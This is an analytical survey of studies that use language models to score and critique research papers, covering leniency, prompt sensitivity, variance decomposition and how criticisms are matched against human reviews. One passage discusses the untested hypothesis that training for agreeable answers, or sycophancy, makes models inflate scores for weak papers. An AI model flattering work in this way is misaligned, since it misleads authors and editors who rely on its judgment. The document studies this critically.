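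| Model | α of panel, ICLR | α of panel, NeurIPS | Estimated α, LLM–human, ICLR | Scores that would have to change to match the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 11% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.16 | 63% |
| Humans only | 0.34 | 0.24 | – | – |

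The published values run from 0.14 to 0.36, but the estimated ones run from −0.16 to 0.39. Gemma and Qwen seem to agree with people hardly better than chance, and DeepSeek does worse than chance. By a similar calculation, giving every paper the average human score would produce a panel α of about 0.25, more than any of these three. (The running text of the paper ranks Gemma second, but its own table puts OpenReviewer there by a wide margin.)

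α penalizes generous scoring, so these low values don't prove that the three models rank papers badly. The last column shows how much of the problem may lie in the scores' distribution. DeepSeek gave 59% of papers an 8 and 15% a 2, compared with 10% and 1% for human reviewers. These figures are for the longer of the two prompts, and most of the models scored quite differently with the shorter one, as the next section describes.

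OpenReviewer's scores have almost the same distribution as the human ones, closer than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 has the higher α. This is possible because a model can match the human distribution by having the right leniency and spread, even if it can't rank papers. For example, a program that drew scores at random from the human distribution would match it.

Only GPT-5 raised α above the human level, and the gain was small. On ICLR, it was 0.017 to 0.027 for papers from 2021 to 2023 and less than 0.01 for papers from 2024 and 2025. OpenReviewer also did worst relative to the humans on the 2025 papers, at both conferences. Training on some of the older reviews could explain both results, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

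### Why weak papers get the most generous scores

The four models that Qin and colleagues compared exceeded human scores most on the papers that humans rated lowest. On papers with a mean human score that rounds to 4 or less, the models scored 2.40 to 3.22 points higher than humans did. The gap was 1.19 to 1.73 points on papers with a mean that rounds to 5 or 6. On papers that humans rated higher, some models scored above the humans and others below.

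It is tempting to conclude that LLMs fail to notice serious flaws, but any lenient model with a modest correlation will show this pattern. Let b be the number of points by which the LLM's average score rises when the human mean rises by one point. In a straight-line model,

b = r · s_A / s_H

where s_A and s_H are again the spreads of the LLM's scores and the human means. For papers with a human mean of h, the average excess is

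excess(h) = bias + (1 − b) · (H̄ − h)

where H̄ is the human average over all papers. The first term is leniency. The second depends on ranking ability and on how much of the scale the model uses, since a low r and a small s_A both make b small.

For DeepSeek-V3.2 with the standard prompt, the bias is 1.33 and the correlation is about 0.42. Its scores seem to vary about 70% as much as the human means, which gives a b of about 0.3. Papers 1.5 points below the average would score 1.33 + (1 − 0.3) · 1.5 ≈ 2.4 points too high, which is in line with the reported range. The bias and b can therefore account for these high scores without the model being any worse at judging bad papers in particular.

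Noise in the human scores also contributes to the excess, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' similar results. Because of this noise, even a perfect judge would have a b of around 0.7 on these data and would appear to overrate the same papers by about half a point. So noise explains a small part of the excess, and most of it comes from the models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have given papers a very narrow range of scores in this study. The three groups of papers account for 78% of the variation in its errors, and they would account for nearly 80% if it had given every paper the same score. For GPT-5 mini, they account for 40%.

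*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found an even steeper pattern with nine open-weight models. The models' MAE was 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower, but only about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher. The paper describes this as reasonable accuracy on good papers. But the models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0. A program that gave every paper an 8 would also be close on the good papers and five points or more off on the worst.

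### Economics and social science

Most of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences. One exception is *Just Ask the Model*, which uses evaluations from The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of working papers. GPT-5 Pro rated 60 papers in economics and social science with the same rubric and guidelines as the human experts. Its rank agreement with them on overall quality was at least as high as that between two experts. The most consistent difference was that the model's ratings were less extreme.

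Earlier results from the same project, in *Public Research Evaluation*, show that the apparent agreement depends heavily on the measure. On 40 papers, GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a Spearman's ρ of 0.67 with the human ratings, a Pearson's r of 0.43, and an α of 0.12. If the model's ratings had had the same average and spread as the human ones, α would have been close to r, so much of the gap between α and r must come from differences in average or spread. The average error was 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.

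GPT-5 Pro's ρ of 0.67 on Unjournal papers is far higher than any prompted model has reached on ICLR papers, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.81. The Unjournal also selects the papers it evaluates, and its experts may agree with each other more than ICLR's reviewers do, which would let any model reach a higher ρ. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 Pro is a better reviewer than the models in the other studies.

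### Size, reasoning and training

**Size** explains little across model families. OpenReviewer, with 8 billion parameters, had a much higher α than DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-9B were about equally generous to ICLR papers. When Akella and colleagues had five models rate papers from their abstracts alone, Llama-3.3-70B had a rank correlation of 0.001 with the human scores, while a 49-billion-parameter model that Nvidia derived from it had 0.148. Size may still help within a family. In the ARR study, GPT-5.4 agreed better with human reviewers than GPT-5.4-mini.

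Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not consistently agree more closely with human reviewers. Among the nine open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest MAE and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, and both are reasoning models. In the Unjournal comparison, reasoning models did better than lightweight ones such as GPT-4o-mini, but the lightweight models are also smaller and older, which may explain some of the difference. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would better isolate the effect of reasoning.

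**Training on reviews** has the best support. OpenReviewer comes closest to the human score distribution and is second only to GPT-5 in agreement, although it is a small model. After training on human scores, the even smaller SciBERT ranked ICLR papers far better than any prompted model. There is no comparison between OpenReviewer and the same Llama model without the extra training. However, Llama-3.3-70B, a larger relative, was the most generous of the 12 models in the benchmark by Li, Xiong and colleagues, which suggests that the training at least made OpenReviewer less lenient.

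**Training for agreeable answers** is the most popular explanation for generous scores and the one with the least evidence. Companies adjust their chatbots according to which answers people prefer, and people may prefer praise. Akella and colleagues suggest that this "sycophancy" keeps models from giving low scores, but they didn't test it. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are also chat models, tend to give lower scores than human reviewers. None of these studies compared one model before and after this stage of training, though that would settle much of the question.

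## Why no prompt is best for every model, and how much is chance

The best prompt for one model can be among the worst for another. In a test of 58 similar prompts, those that worked well with Gemma3 tended to work badly with GPT-4.1-mini. Some differences between prompts are also due to chance, and researchers can't tell how many if they run each prompt only once.

One reason no prompt is best for every model is that some models score papers too high and others too low. If an instruction to be strict lowered every score by one point, it would reduce Llama-3.3-70B's bias on ICLR 2025 papers from 1.81 to 0.81, but it would move GPT-5.4's further from zero, from −0.54 to −1.54.

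Models can also respond differently to the same change in prompt, which statisticians call an interaction. Żurawicki and colleagues used a short prompt and a longer one. On ICLR papers, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence rose from 0.50 points above the human median with the longer prompt to 1.12 with the short one, while GPT-5's fell from 0.28 to 0.04. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 0.62 − (−0.24) = 0.86 points on a five-point scale.

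### The same papers under two prompts

The short prompt asks for a rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). The longer one uses the conference's rating labels from that year. Żurawicki and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to measure the agreement between each model's two sets of scores. For GPT-5, α was 0.76 on ICLR and 0.47 on NeurIPS. For the other four models, it was near zero or negative, and they conclude that the prompt's phrasing affects these models' scores more than the paper's content does.

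That doesn't follow, because α also falls when a prompt merely makes a model more lenient. Suppose two prompts put many papers in exactly the same order, with the same standard deviation s, but one gives every paper d points more. With squared distances,

α = (4s² − d²) / (4s² + d²)

A shift of one standard deviation lowers α from 1 to 0.6, and a shift of two lowers it to 0, even though the model still ranks the papers in the same order.

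The next table shows how much the scores shifted. The means are calculated from the published score distributions, which combine both conferences.

| Model | Mean, longer prompt | Mean, short prompt | Most common score, longer prompt | Most common score, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6 (32%) | 7 (34%) |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6 (30%) | 6 (32%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 (37%) | 8 (57%) |
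| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8 (44%) | 8 (52%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8 (59%) | 8 (93%) |

DeepSeek gave 93% of papers an 8 with the short prompt. Because those scores barely vary, its α could hardly have risen above 0.1, even if it had never ranked two papers in opposite orders with the two prompts. For Gemma and Qwen, a rough calculation from the score distributions suggests that the scores from the two prompts could correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 and still have an α of zero. A low α for these three models is therefore weak evidence that their scores didn't depend on the papers.

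By contrast, OpenReviewer's score distribution hardly moved, so a change in leniency can't explain its low α. Either the phrasing of the prompts or the model's random choice of words could explain it, and the study can't separate the two because it has just one review per paper and prompt. One published example suggests that OpenReviewer can be very erratic. Given its original prompt and a paper about teaching people to see subtle differences between images, it wrote a review that discusses error bounds for regression.

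The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenReviewer's fairly good agreement with people. On ICLR, its estimated α with a human reviewer was 0.29, compared with 0.34 between two humans. If two sets of scores both track the reviewers' shared opinion this well, their α with each other should be about 0.29² / 0.34 ≈ 0.25. Either the short prompt made the model much worse, or "near zero" is an imprecise description of the result.

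The two prompts also use different rating scales for NeurIPS 2025. The longer prompt uses the conference's scale from 1 to 6, while the short prompt's scale still goes up to 10. DeepSeek gave the image paper an 8 with the short prompt and a 5 with the longer one, where 5 means "Accept", so the two verdicts are similar. If the comparison used the raw numbers, the change of scale lowered α on NeurIPS and may explain part of GPT-5's drop from 0.76 to 0.47.

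Running each prompt twice would have mostly settled how much of the difference between prompts is chance, because phrasing matters only to the extent that two prompts disagree more than two runs of the same prompt do.

### Fifty-eight similar prompts

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) includes such repeated runs, at least for one model. It uses 2,780 health and life science articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. Each model read an article's title and abstract and rated its quality from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading). Every run used the assessment's reviewer instructions as standing instructions, and only the short request after them varied.

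Many of the 58 requests differ only in whether they use the verb "score", "rate", "grade" or "assess". Others list the permitted scores, allow values in between, or tell the model to judge from the title and abstract. Gemma3-27B answered each request ten times for each article, giving about 1.6 million answers in all. The study averaged each set of ten scores and computed the rank correlation between the averages and the reference scores.

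The reference scores are a weak point because they all come from one person, so the correlations show how well a model predicts that person's scores. This matters less for comparing prompts than for judging how good the models are, since every prompt is judged against the same scores. But a prompt's wording could still do well by matching that person's quirks. Scores also shift more easily in this task than in a full review, because the model sees only an abstract and answers with only a number.

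The wordings that mention the title and abstract and list the four scores mean practically the same thing, but their correlations range from 0.176 to 0.279. Each of these two figures comes from a group of three wordings whose scores the study combined before correlating them. The individual wordings in those groups had average correlations of 0.167 and 0.229, so the gap is somewhat smaller for someone who picks one prompt.

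Leaving out the title and abstract made a bigger difference, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of scores that changed when Gemma3 answered the same request again.

| Request to Gemma3 | Average ρ | Scores changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions title and abstract; "just give a score out of" the four listed scores | 0.167 | 0.6% |
| Mentions title and abstract; lists the four scores more briefly | 0.229 | 1.4% |
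| No such mention; "from 1\* to 4\*" | 0.232 | 2.9% |
| No such mention; lists the four scores | 0.348 | 3.1% |
| No such mention; lists half points too | 0.355 | 9.1% |
| No such mention; allows "a value between" | 0.377 | 29.3% |

The less stable prompts mostly have the higher correlations. This can happen because Gemma3 usually answers 3*. In one typical run, it gave that score to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles. With so many ties, even a model that never put two articles in the wrong order would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with a reference that had no ties. If ten runs give slightly different answers, their average separates articles that a single run leaves tied. A prompt that allows intermediate scores does the same within one run.

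So a better prompt here may only make the score reflect more of the model's existing judgment, without improving that judgment. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the requests with "from 1\* to 4\*" and with the four scores listed had nearly the same rerun rate but correlations of 0.232 and 0.348.

### The best prompts don't carry over

Five other models answered the same 58 requests once for each article. The last column of the next table gives the Pearson correlation between each model's 58 results and Gemma3's, which shows whether the prompts that worked well with Gemma3 also worked well with that model.

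| Model | Lowest ρ | Average ρ | Highest ρ | Similarity to Gemma3's best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.448 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.210 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.257 | −0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.12 |
| Magistral Small | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.29 |

The ranking of prompts for GPT-4.1-mini is almost the reverse of the ranking for Gemma3, with a correlation of −0.68. GPT-4.1-mini did best when the prompt mentioned the title and abstract, and worse when it encouraged fractions. The 58 prompts are not independent data points, because they fall into 16 groups of near-copies. Even with only 16 data points, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.88 to −0.28, so the reversal is very unlikely to be chance. But it may be due to very few features of the prompts. Twenty-six of the 58 mention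 the title and abstract, and a single phrase that harms one model and helps another could produce most of the negative correlation.

The weaker similarities are harder to interpret. With 2,780 articles, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02. If 58 prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst would still differ by around 0.09. The expected gap is somewhat smaller because every prompt scores the same articles, so the errors aren't fully independent. DeepSeek-R1's whole range is 0.07, so much of it could be chance, which would limit how strongly its prompt results can correlate with any other model's. Some of the variation is probably real, because the prompts that worked better for DeepSeek-R1 often worked better for Qwen3 too (r = 0.52).

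Chance can't explain why Llama 4 Scout's correlation ranged from 0.027 to 0.403 across prompts. The prompts that worked well for it either gave no scale or described the scale as running from 1\* to 4\*. When the request listed each permitted score, the correlation usually fell sharply. A researcher who used one of those requests would have concluded that the model can barely tell good articles from bad ones.

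### Does the model or the prompt matter more?

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* concludes that the model usually matters more than the prompt, but in the ARR study a better prompt made as much difference as a better model.

An obvious explanation is that the 58 prompts are small rewordings, while the five ARR prompts differ in personas, acceptance rates and score definitions. Some results support this. Excluding one group with many missing scores, Gemma3's best wording beat the average of its group by at most 0.043 when only the verb changed. For three of the five models in the last table, the best of all 58 prompts beat the average by only 0.03 to 0.05.

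The size of a prompt edit is a poor predictor of its effect. Llama 4 Scout's correlation rose or fell by more than 0.3 with prompts that included no persona or acceptance rate, while most of Qin and colleagues' ten prompts ranked papers about equally well despite very different roles and thresholds. Changing which answers a prompt permits seems to be riskier than the length of the edit suggests.

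A simpler explanation is that the prompt looks less important in the newer comparison mainly because its models include one that did well (average correlation 0.400) and one that hardly worked (0.081). That is a range of 0.32, compared with only 0.11 in the ARR study. The effect of prompts is about the same size in both studies. Going from the average prompt to the best one raises the correlation by 0.09, averaged over the five models in the table, and by 0.11 in the ARR study. The effect is much less even across models in the newer comparison, where Llama 4 Scout and Magistral account for most of it.

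This comparison is rough because the best of 58 prompts owes more to luck than the best of five, and the ARR figures use best-match r, a more lenient measure. But it shows that whether the model matters more than the prompt depends on which ones a study tests. Including one bad model makes the choice of model matter more, and the same is true of prompts.

### Dividing the variation into parts

A better way to compare these influences is to estimate how much of the variation in scores each one causes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out a method for LLM ratings in general. Applied to reviews, with the temperature held fixed, it treats each score as a sum:

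score = overall mean + paper + prompt + model + (paper × prompt) + (paper × model) + (prompt × model) + remainder + run

The paper term is the part of a paper's rating that all configurations share. The prompt and model terms measure how strict or lenient each prompt or model is in general. A paper × model term means that a model rates a particular paper higher than its usual leniency would predict, and a prompt × model term means that a prompt makes one model stricter than it makes the others. The remainder covers more complicated combinations. The run term is the variation between repeats of an identical request.

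If these terms are independent, their variances add up. For the average score over N papers, V prompts, M models and R runs of each combination, the variance is

σ²(paper)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(model)/M + σ²(paper × prompt)/(N·V) + σ²(paper × model)/(N·M) + σ²(prompt × model)/(V·M) + σ²(remainder)/(N·V·M) + σ²(run)/(N·V·M·R)

A study can reduce each part only by averaging over whatever varies in that part. Adding papers does not correct for a prompt that is too strict, and adding runs reduces only the last part.

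Here is an invented example for scores on a ten-point scale. None of these numbers comes from a real study.

| Part | Invented variance |
|---|---|
| Paper | 0.60 |
| Prompt | 0.40 |
| Model | 0.50 |
| Paper × prompt | 0.10 |
| Paper × model | 0.30 |
| Prompt × model | 0.20 |
| Remainder | 0.10 |
| Run | 0.30 |

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 papers once each, with one prompt and one model, to estimate how generous LLM reviewers are in general. The parts of the variance that involve papers or runs almost vanish, because they are divided by 1,000. The prompt, model and prompt × model parts remain in full, so the variance is about 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.10, and the standard error is about 1.05 points. A standard error calculated only from the spread of scores across papers would be √(1.40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04. Scoring another 10,000 papers would reduce this 0.04 further but barely change the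 1.05.

Messing found a less extreme form of the same problem in real data. In analyses of AI safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The calculation changes if the aim is to rank papers. General strictness or leniency then does no harm, and only the parts that differ between papers matter:

noise = σ²(paper × prompt)/V + σ²(paper × model)/M + σ²(remainder)/(V·M) + σ²(run)/(V·M·R)

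With the invented variances, ten reviews of each paper can reduce the noise a little or a lot:

| Reviews of each paper | Noise | Share of variance due to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.80 | 43% |
| Ten runs of one prompt and model | 0.53 | 53% |
| Ten prompts, one model | 0.35 | 63% |
| Five prompts with each of two models | 0.21 | 74% |

Repeating the same request ten times removes most of the run noise but not the biases specific to the model and the prompt. The order of the last three rows depends on the invented numbers. If run noise were by far the largest part of the variation, it would hardly matter how someone obtained the ten reviews.

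A large paper part doesn't guarantee agreement with people. If every model overrates long papers, the method counts this shared mistake as part of the paper's quality. Messing likewise distinguishes reliability, which the method measures, from correctness, which must be checked against outside evidence such as human scores.

### What the real decompositions show

Two of Messing's examples are relevant to the dispute about models and prompts, though neither is about peer review. In the first, three LLM judges rated whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the combination of response and judge for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its combination with the judge accounted for 12.4%. So the prompts led to about equally strict ratings on average, but the effect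 of wording differed between judges. Averaging over the judges would have hidden this effect and made wording seem unimportant.

The other example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where all the parts involving prompts together made up only 2.7% of the variance. This figure excludes a fifth prompt that mistakenly did not ask for a letter as the answer, which led to many cut-off responses. If Messing had kept this prompt and counted those responses as wrong, the prompts' share would have been 70%.

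The share therefore depends heavily on which prompts a study includes. Messing counts prompts as variants of each other only if they keep the same task, grading criteria and answer format. The ARR prompts don't meet this definition, because one forbids half points and another allows them. Under this definition, changing the rating scale is a separate design choice, and its effect shouldn't count as sensitivity to wording. This supports part of the explanation based on small and large changes, and a change in answer format is the clearest example of one that isn't small.

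None of the studies covered here splits the variation in agreement into parts due to prompt, model and run, though some of the data needed to do so exist. The ARR study ran the open models repeatedly, so its grid is enough to separate the prompt and model parts from the run part. Żurawicki and colleagues' data have no repeated runs, so a split would mix run noise with the variation left over after the prompt and model parts.

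### Five models on transplantation papers

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Wang, 2026) tested models on 200 published papers, 50 from each quarter of a journal ranking. The models had to guess the quarter from the paper, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study checked their guesses against the journal's rank, not human reviews. Good papers appear in low-ranked journals and weak papers in high-ranked ones, and every paper in the sample had already passed peer review. The results are therefore only loosely comparable with agreement figures from ICLR or ARR.

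Wang first tried four prompting techniques, each at four temperatures, with Llama 3.3 on 80 of the papers. The techniques were a plain request, a request with a worked example, a request to reason through several branches ("tree of thoughts"), and retrieval, in which a program searches the paper for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval at a temperature of 0.5 did best, with 35% correct.

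This is weak evidence about prompting. Retrieval was the only technique that drew on the full paper, while the others used the abstract, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of more text. The lead could also be due to chance. The 16 combinations averaged 29% correct, and each percentage, based on 80 papers, has a standard error of about five points. If all 16 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still reach about 38% on average. When Llama 3.3 used the winning settings on all 200 papers, it got only 25% to 28% right.

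All five models then used those settings. Their accuracy ranged from 25% to 35%, but their guesses were very different. With no author affiliation shown, Llama 3.3 placed 74% of the papers in the second quarter, while Gemma 2 placed 79% in the third. Asking the models to be a little more critical might move many of Llama's guesses down to the third quarter and many of Gemma's down to the fourth, which would affect their accuracy differently. The study can't show whether this happens, because it compared prompts on only one model and models on only one prompt. The settings Wang chose for Llama 3.3 may have been poor for the other four.

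## Agreement on a paper's strengths and weaknesses

Some studies compare the criticisms in LLM and human reviews as well as the scores, but they report very different levels of overlap. In the ARR study, the best model made about half of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, while in PRAIB, GPT-5 made 93%. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the studies decide whether two criticisms match.

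### Counting shared points

Researchers first split each review into individual points, because one sentence can contain several. For example, "The method is elegant, but the experiments use one dataset and report no error bars" contains a strength and two weaknesses. An LLM judge then matches the LLM's points to the human's. Recall is the share of human points that the LLM covers, and precision is the share of the LLM's points that match at least one human point. If a human lists five weaknesses, an LLM lists ten, and five of the LLM's points cover four of the human's, recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.5.

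Hatzel and colleagues used a single prompt to have Qwen3.6-35B split the human review into points, look for each point in the LLM review and count the matches. Żurawicki and colleagues used two smaller models on their 200 papers from 2025, which have 804 human reviews. Qwen3.5-9B extracted the individual points, and Gemma-3-12B judged, yes or no, whether one point covered another.

### Why long reviews have high recall

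Recall has no penalty for listing too much. Suppose each weakness in an LLM review has the same chance p of matching a given human weakness, independently of the others. With n weaknesses,

recall = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, five weaknesses give a recall of 0.67 and ten give 0.89. We can also invert the formula to estimate p for each model in PRAIB from its recall and average number of weaknesses. Human reviews had 5.6 weaknesses on average.

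| Model | Weaknesses per review | Recall | Estimated p | Predicted precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.3 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 10.2 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

DeepSeek has the lowest recall and GPT-5 the highest, but their estimated values of p are almost the same. If GPT-5 had listed only 4.3 weaknesses, it would have a recall of 0.68 according to the formula, slightly below DeepSeek's.

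This model is crude, since some criticisms are much more common than others and the length of OpenReviewer's lists varies enormously. But the same p also predicts precision closely for every LLM except DeepSeek, given that each LLM point has about 5.6 human points it could match.

GPT-5's extra points don't seem to be filler. Its points match human ones about as often as DeepSeek's do, and its precision is the highest of the five models.

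Recall is usually higher for strengths than for weaknesses, averaging 0.89 and 0.79 respectively across the five models. Żurawicki and colleagues attribute this to the models listing more strengths than humans do, but that can't be the only reason. DeepSeek listed 5.2 strengths per review, with a recall of 0.92, which implies a p of 0.39, well above its 0.24 for weaknesses. Praise is probably easier to match because so much of it is generic. Recall was also higher for strengths in Preiss and Yang's health papers, by a much wider margin.

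### Half of the human weaknesses or nearly all

In the ARR study, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall of weaknesses, at about 0.48 on accepted papers and 0.54 on rejected ones. Gemma-3-27B had the highest recall of strengths, at 0.59 on accepted papers and 0.48 on rejected ones, but was among the worst models on score error. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 really noticed so much less than GPT-5, or less than DeepSeek-V3.

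The matching rules are very different. Hatzel and colleagues tell their judge that a vague, generic criticism does not match a specific technical flaw. In PRAIB, the LLM's point only has to contain "at least one substantive piece of information" from the human's. Suppose a human writes that a translation experiment omits the strongest recent system, so the claimed gain may disappear, and an LLM asks for more baselines. These points don't match under Hatzel and colleagues' rule, but they probably do under PRAIB's. PRAIB also keeps each claim together with its supporting reasons when it splits human reviews into points, so a single human point contains several pieces of information that the LLM's point could match.

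The judge's mistakes also add up. Comparing one GPT-5 review with one human review takes about 57 yes-or-no answers. If the judge wrongly answers yes 5% of the time, a weakness that only the human reviewer raised has a 41% chance of counting as covered by GPT-5. The chance is 20% for DeepSeek, because it lists fewer weaknesses. We don't know the real error rate. Żurawicki and colleagues checked that the extracted points matched the original wording, but they report no human check of the yes-or-no answers. Hatzel and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't validate their judge. Each judge also graded its own reviews, though neither model came first.

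The number of points probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Hatzel and colleagues asked for concise bullet points, so the models may have listed fewer weaknesses, though the paper doesn't report how many. But with GPT-5's p from the table, a recall of 0.5 would require fewer than three weaknesses per review.

The venue could matter too, since one study uses ARR papers and the other ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Some PRAIB papers may be revised versions in which the authors had already fixed what the reviewers criticized, but that should lower recall. Żurawicki and colleagues argue that GPT-5's recall of over 0.9 shows the revised versions are reliable substitutes for the originals, but a lenient judge could also produce that figure.

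The matching rule and the judge therefore seem the most likely causes. Running both judges on the same reviews would take little compute and answer most of the question.

Neither study reports how often a second human reviewer raises a weakness that the first one raised, so it is hard to tell whether 0.5 is low. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline from 600 papers at three machine-learning conferences. It merged flaws that described the same problem and found that 83.6% of the distinct flaws in human reviews came from a single reviewer. If each of the others came from two reviewers, only about 28% of the flaws a reviewer raised were also raised by another reviewer. By that standard, 0.5 is high. But in one case study, the merging missed duplicates and left 52 entries for only about 24 different flaws. If this happened often, the 83.6% figure is too high and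 the baseline understates how much humans agree.

### What humans and LLMs criticize

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared the themes of criticism across their 300 ICLR papers, rather than matching points within each paper. They converted every weakness into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the embeddings into 14 themes. Humans and the three LLMs shared several major themes, including limited evidence for broad claims and weak theoretical analysis. But missing or weak comparisons with baselines made up a larger share of the LLMs' criticisms, and computing requirements made up a larger share of the humans'.

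One possible reason is that an LLM can ask for another baseline on almost any paper, while how much computing a method needs matters most to people who might have to run it, but this is a guess. The themes are also somewhat arbitrary, because no particular number of groups clearly fit the data best. The share of criticisms in each theme also doesn't measure agreement on individual papers. Humans and LLMs could each devote 10% of their criticisms to baselines while criticizing different papers.

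Word counts seem to show the opposite. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 15 most common review terms for humans and for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. "Baseline" appears only on the human list, and "theoretical" comes first for all three models. The two results may not conflict, because an LLM can complain about baselines without using the word. The counts also cover whole reviews, including praise, and these models are older than the ones in the ICLR study.

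### Revised prompts and retrieved reviews

Chen and colleagues also tried to make LLM reviews more like human ones, using 480 further papers. In a revised prompt, they asked the model for three to six strengths and as many weaknesses, written in the first person with light hedging, and told it to cite specific equations, figures or settings. They also tested retrieval by adding human reviews of other papers to the prompt. The table shows the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the LLM and human texts, where 1 is the maximum.

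| Section and model | Plain prompt | Revised prompt | Plain + retrieval | Revised + retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 0.351 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.434 |
| Weaknesses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.337 | 0.457 | 0.311 | 0.492 |
| Weaknesses, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.209 | 0.454 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.424 | 0.506 |
| Strengths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.371 | 0.479 | 0.199 | 0.454 |
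| Strengths, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.442 | 0.168 | 0.423 |

The revised prompt raised similarity to human reviews for every model, though it barely changed the similarity of the strengths GPT-4o listed. Whether retrieval raised or lowered similarity depended on the prompt and the model. With the plain prompt, retrieval made the weaknesses GPT-4o listed more similar to human ones, but made those listed by Claude and DeepSeek less similar. With the revised prompt, it made Claude's and DeepSeek's weaknesses more similar and had no effect on GPT-4o's.

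For complete reviews with the plain prompt, retrieval raised similarity for Claude as well as GPT-4o, and Claude's score rose from 0.431 to 0.470. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval helps GPT-4o but degrades Claude is therefore too simple. They call this difference the "RAG paradox" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation).

It is also unclear whether the more similar reviews share more criticisms with the human ones. The revised prompt includes instructions to use human-sounding phrasing, and the retrieved reviews supply examples of it, so part of the gain in similarity may come from style. Chen and colleagues tested the structural and style instructions separately. Reviews generated with only the structural instructions scored 47 on a measure of specific references to the paper, compared with 15 for the plain prompt and 7 for only the style instructions. But this test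 measured the quality of the reviews, not their similarity to human ones, so it doesn't show which instructions raised the similarity.

Text similarity can be a very weak test of content. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERTScore, another embedding-based measure, fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 points when reviews were compared with human reviews of a different paper.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

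A recall figure depends on the configuration of the LLM judge as well as the configuration that wrote the review. Phan and colleagues used 30 papers to test how the judge's prompt affects its grades. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded human reviews and those of five automated systems on several qualities, including how many flaws each review identified. They repeated the grading with paraphrased prompts and with prompts that kept the definitions but dropped the examples. They also reran the original prompts to see how much the results change by chance.

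Six kinds of reviewer form 15 pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs switched order, calculated from the published rank correlations (Kendall's τ). A random reordering would switch seven or eight of them on average.

| Quality | Paraphrased prompts | Definitions only | Original prompts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws found | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Minor flaws found | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Constructiveness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
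| Support for claims about novelty | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Depth of argument | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Critical flaws listed first | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Rewording the prompts changed the rankings on the two flaw measures about as little as rerunning the same prompts did. The rankings on novelty, depth and order were too unstable on 30 papers to show much about the effect of wording. Dropping the examples raised every system's depth score by 0.05 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt can change the scores themselves as well as the ranking.

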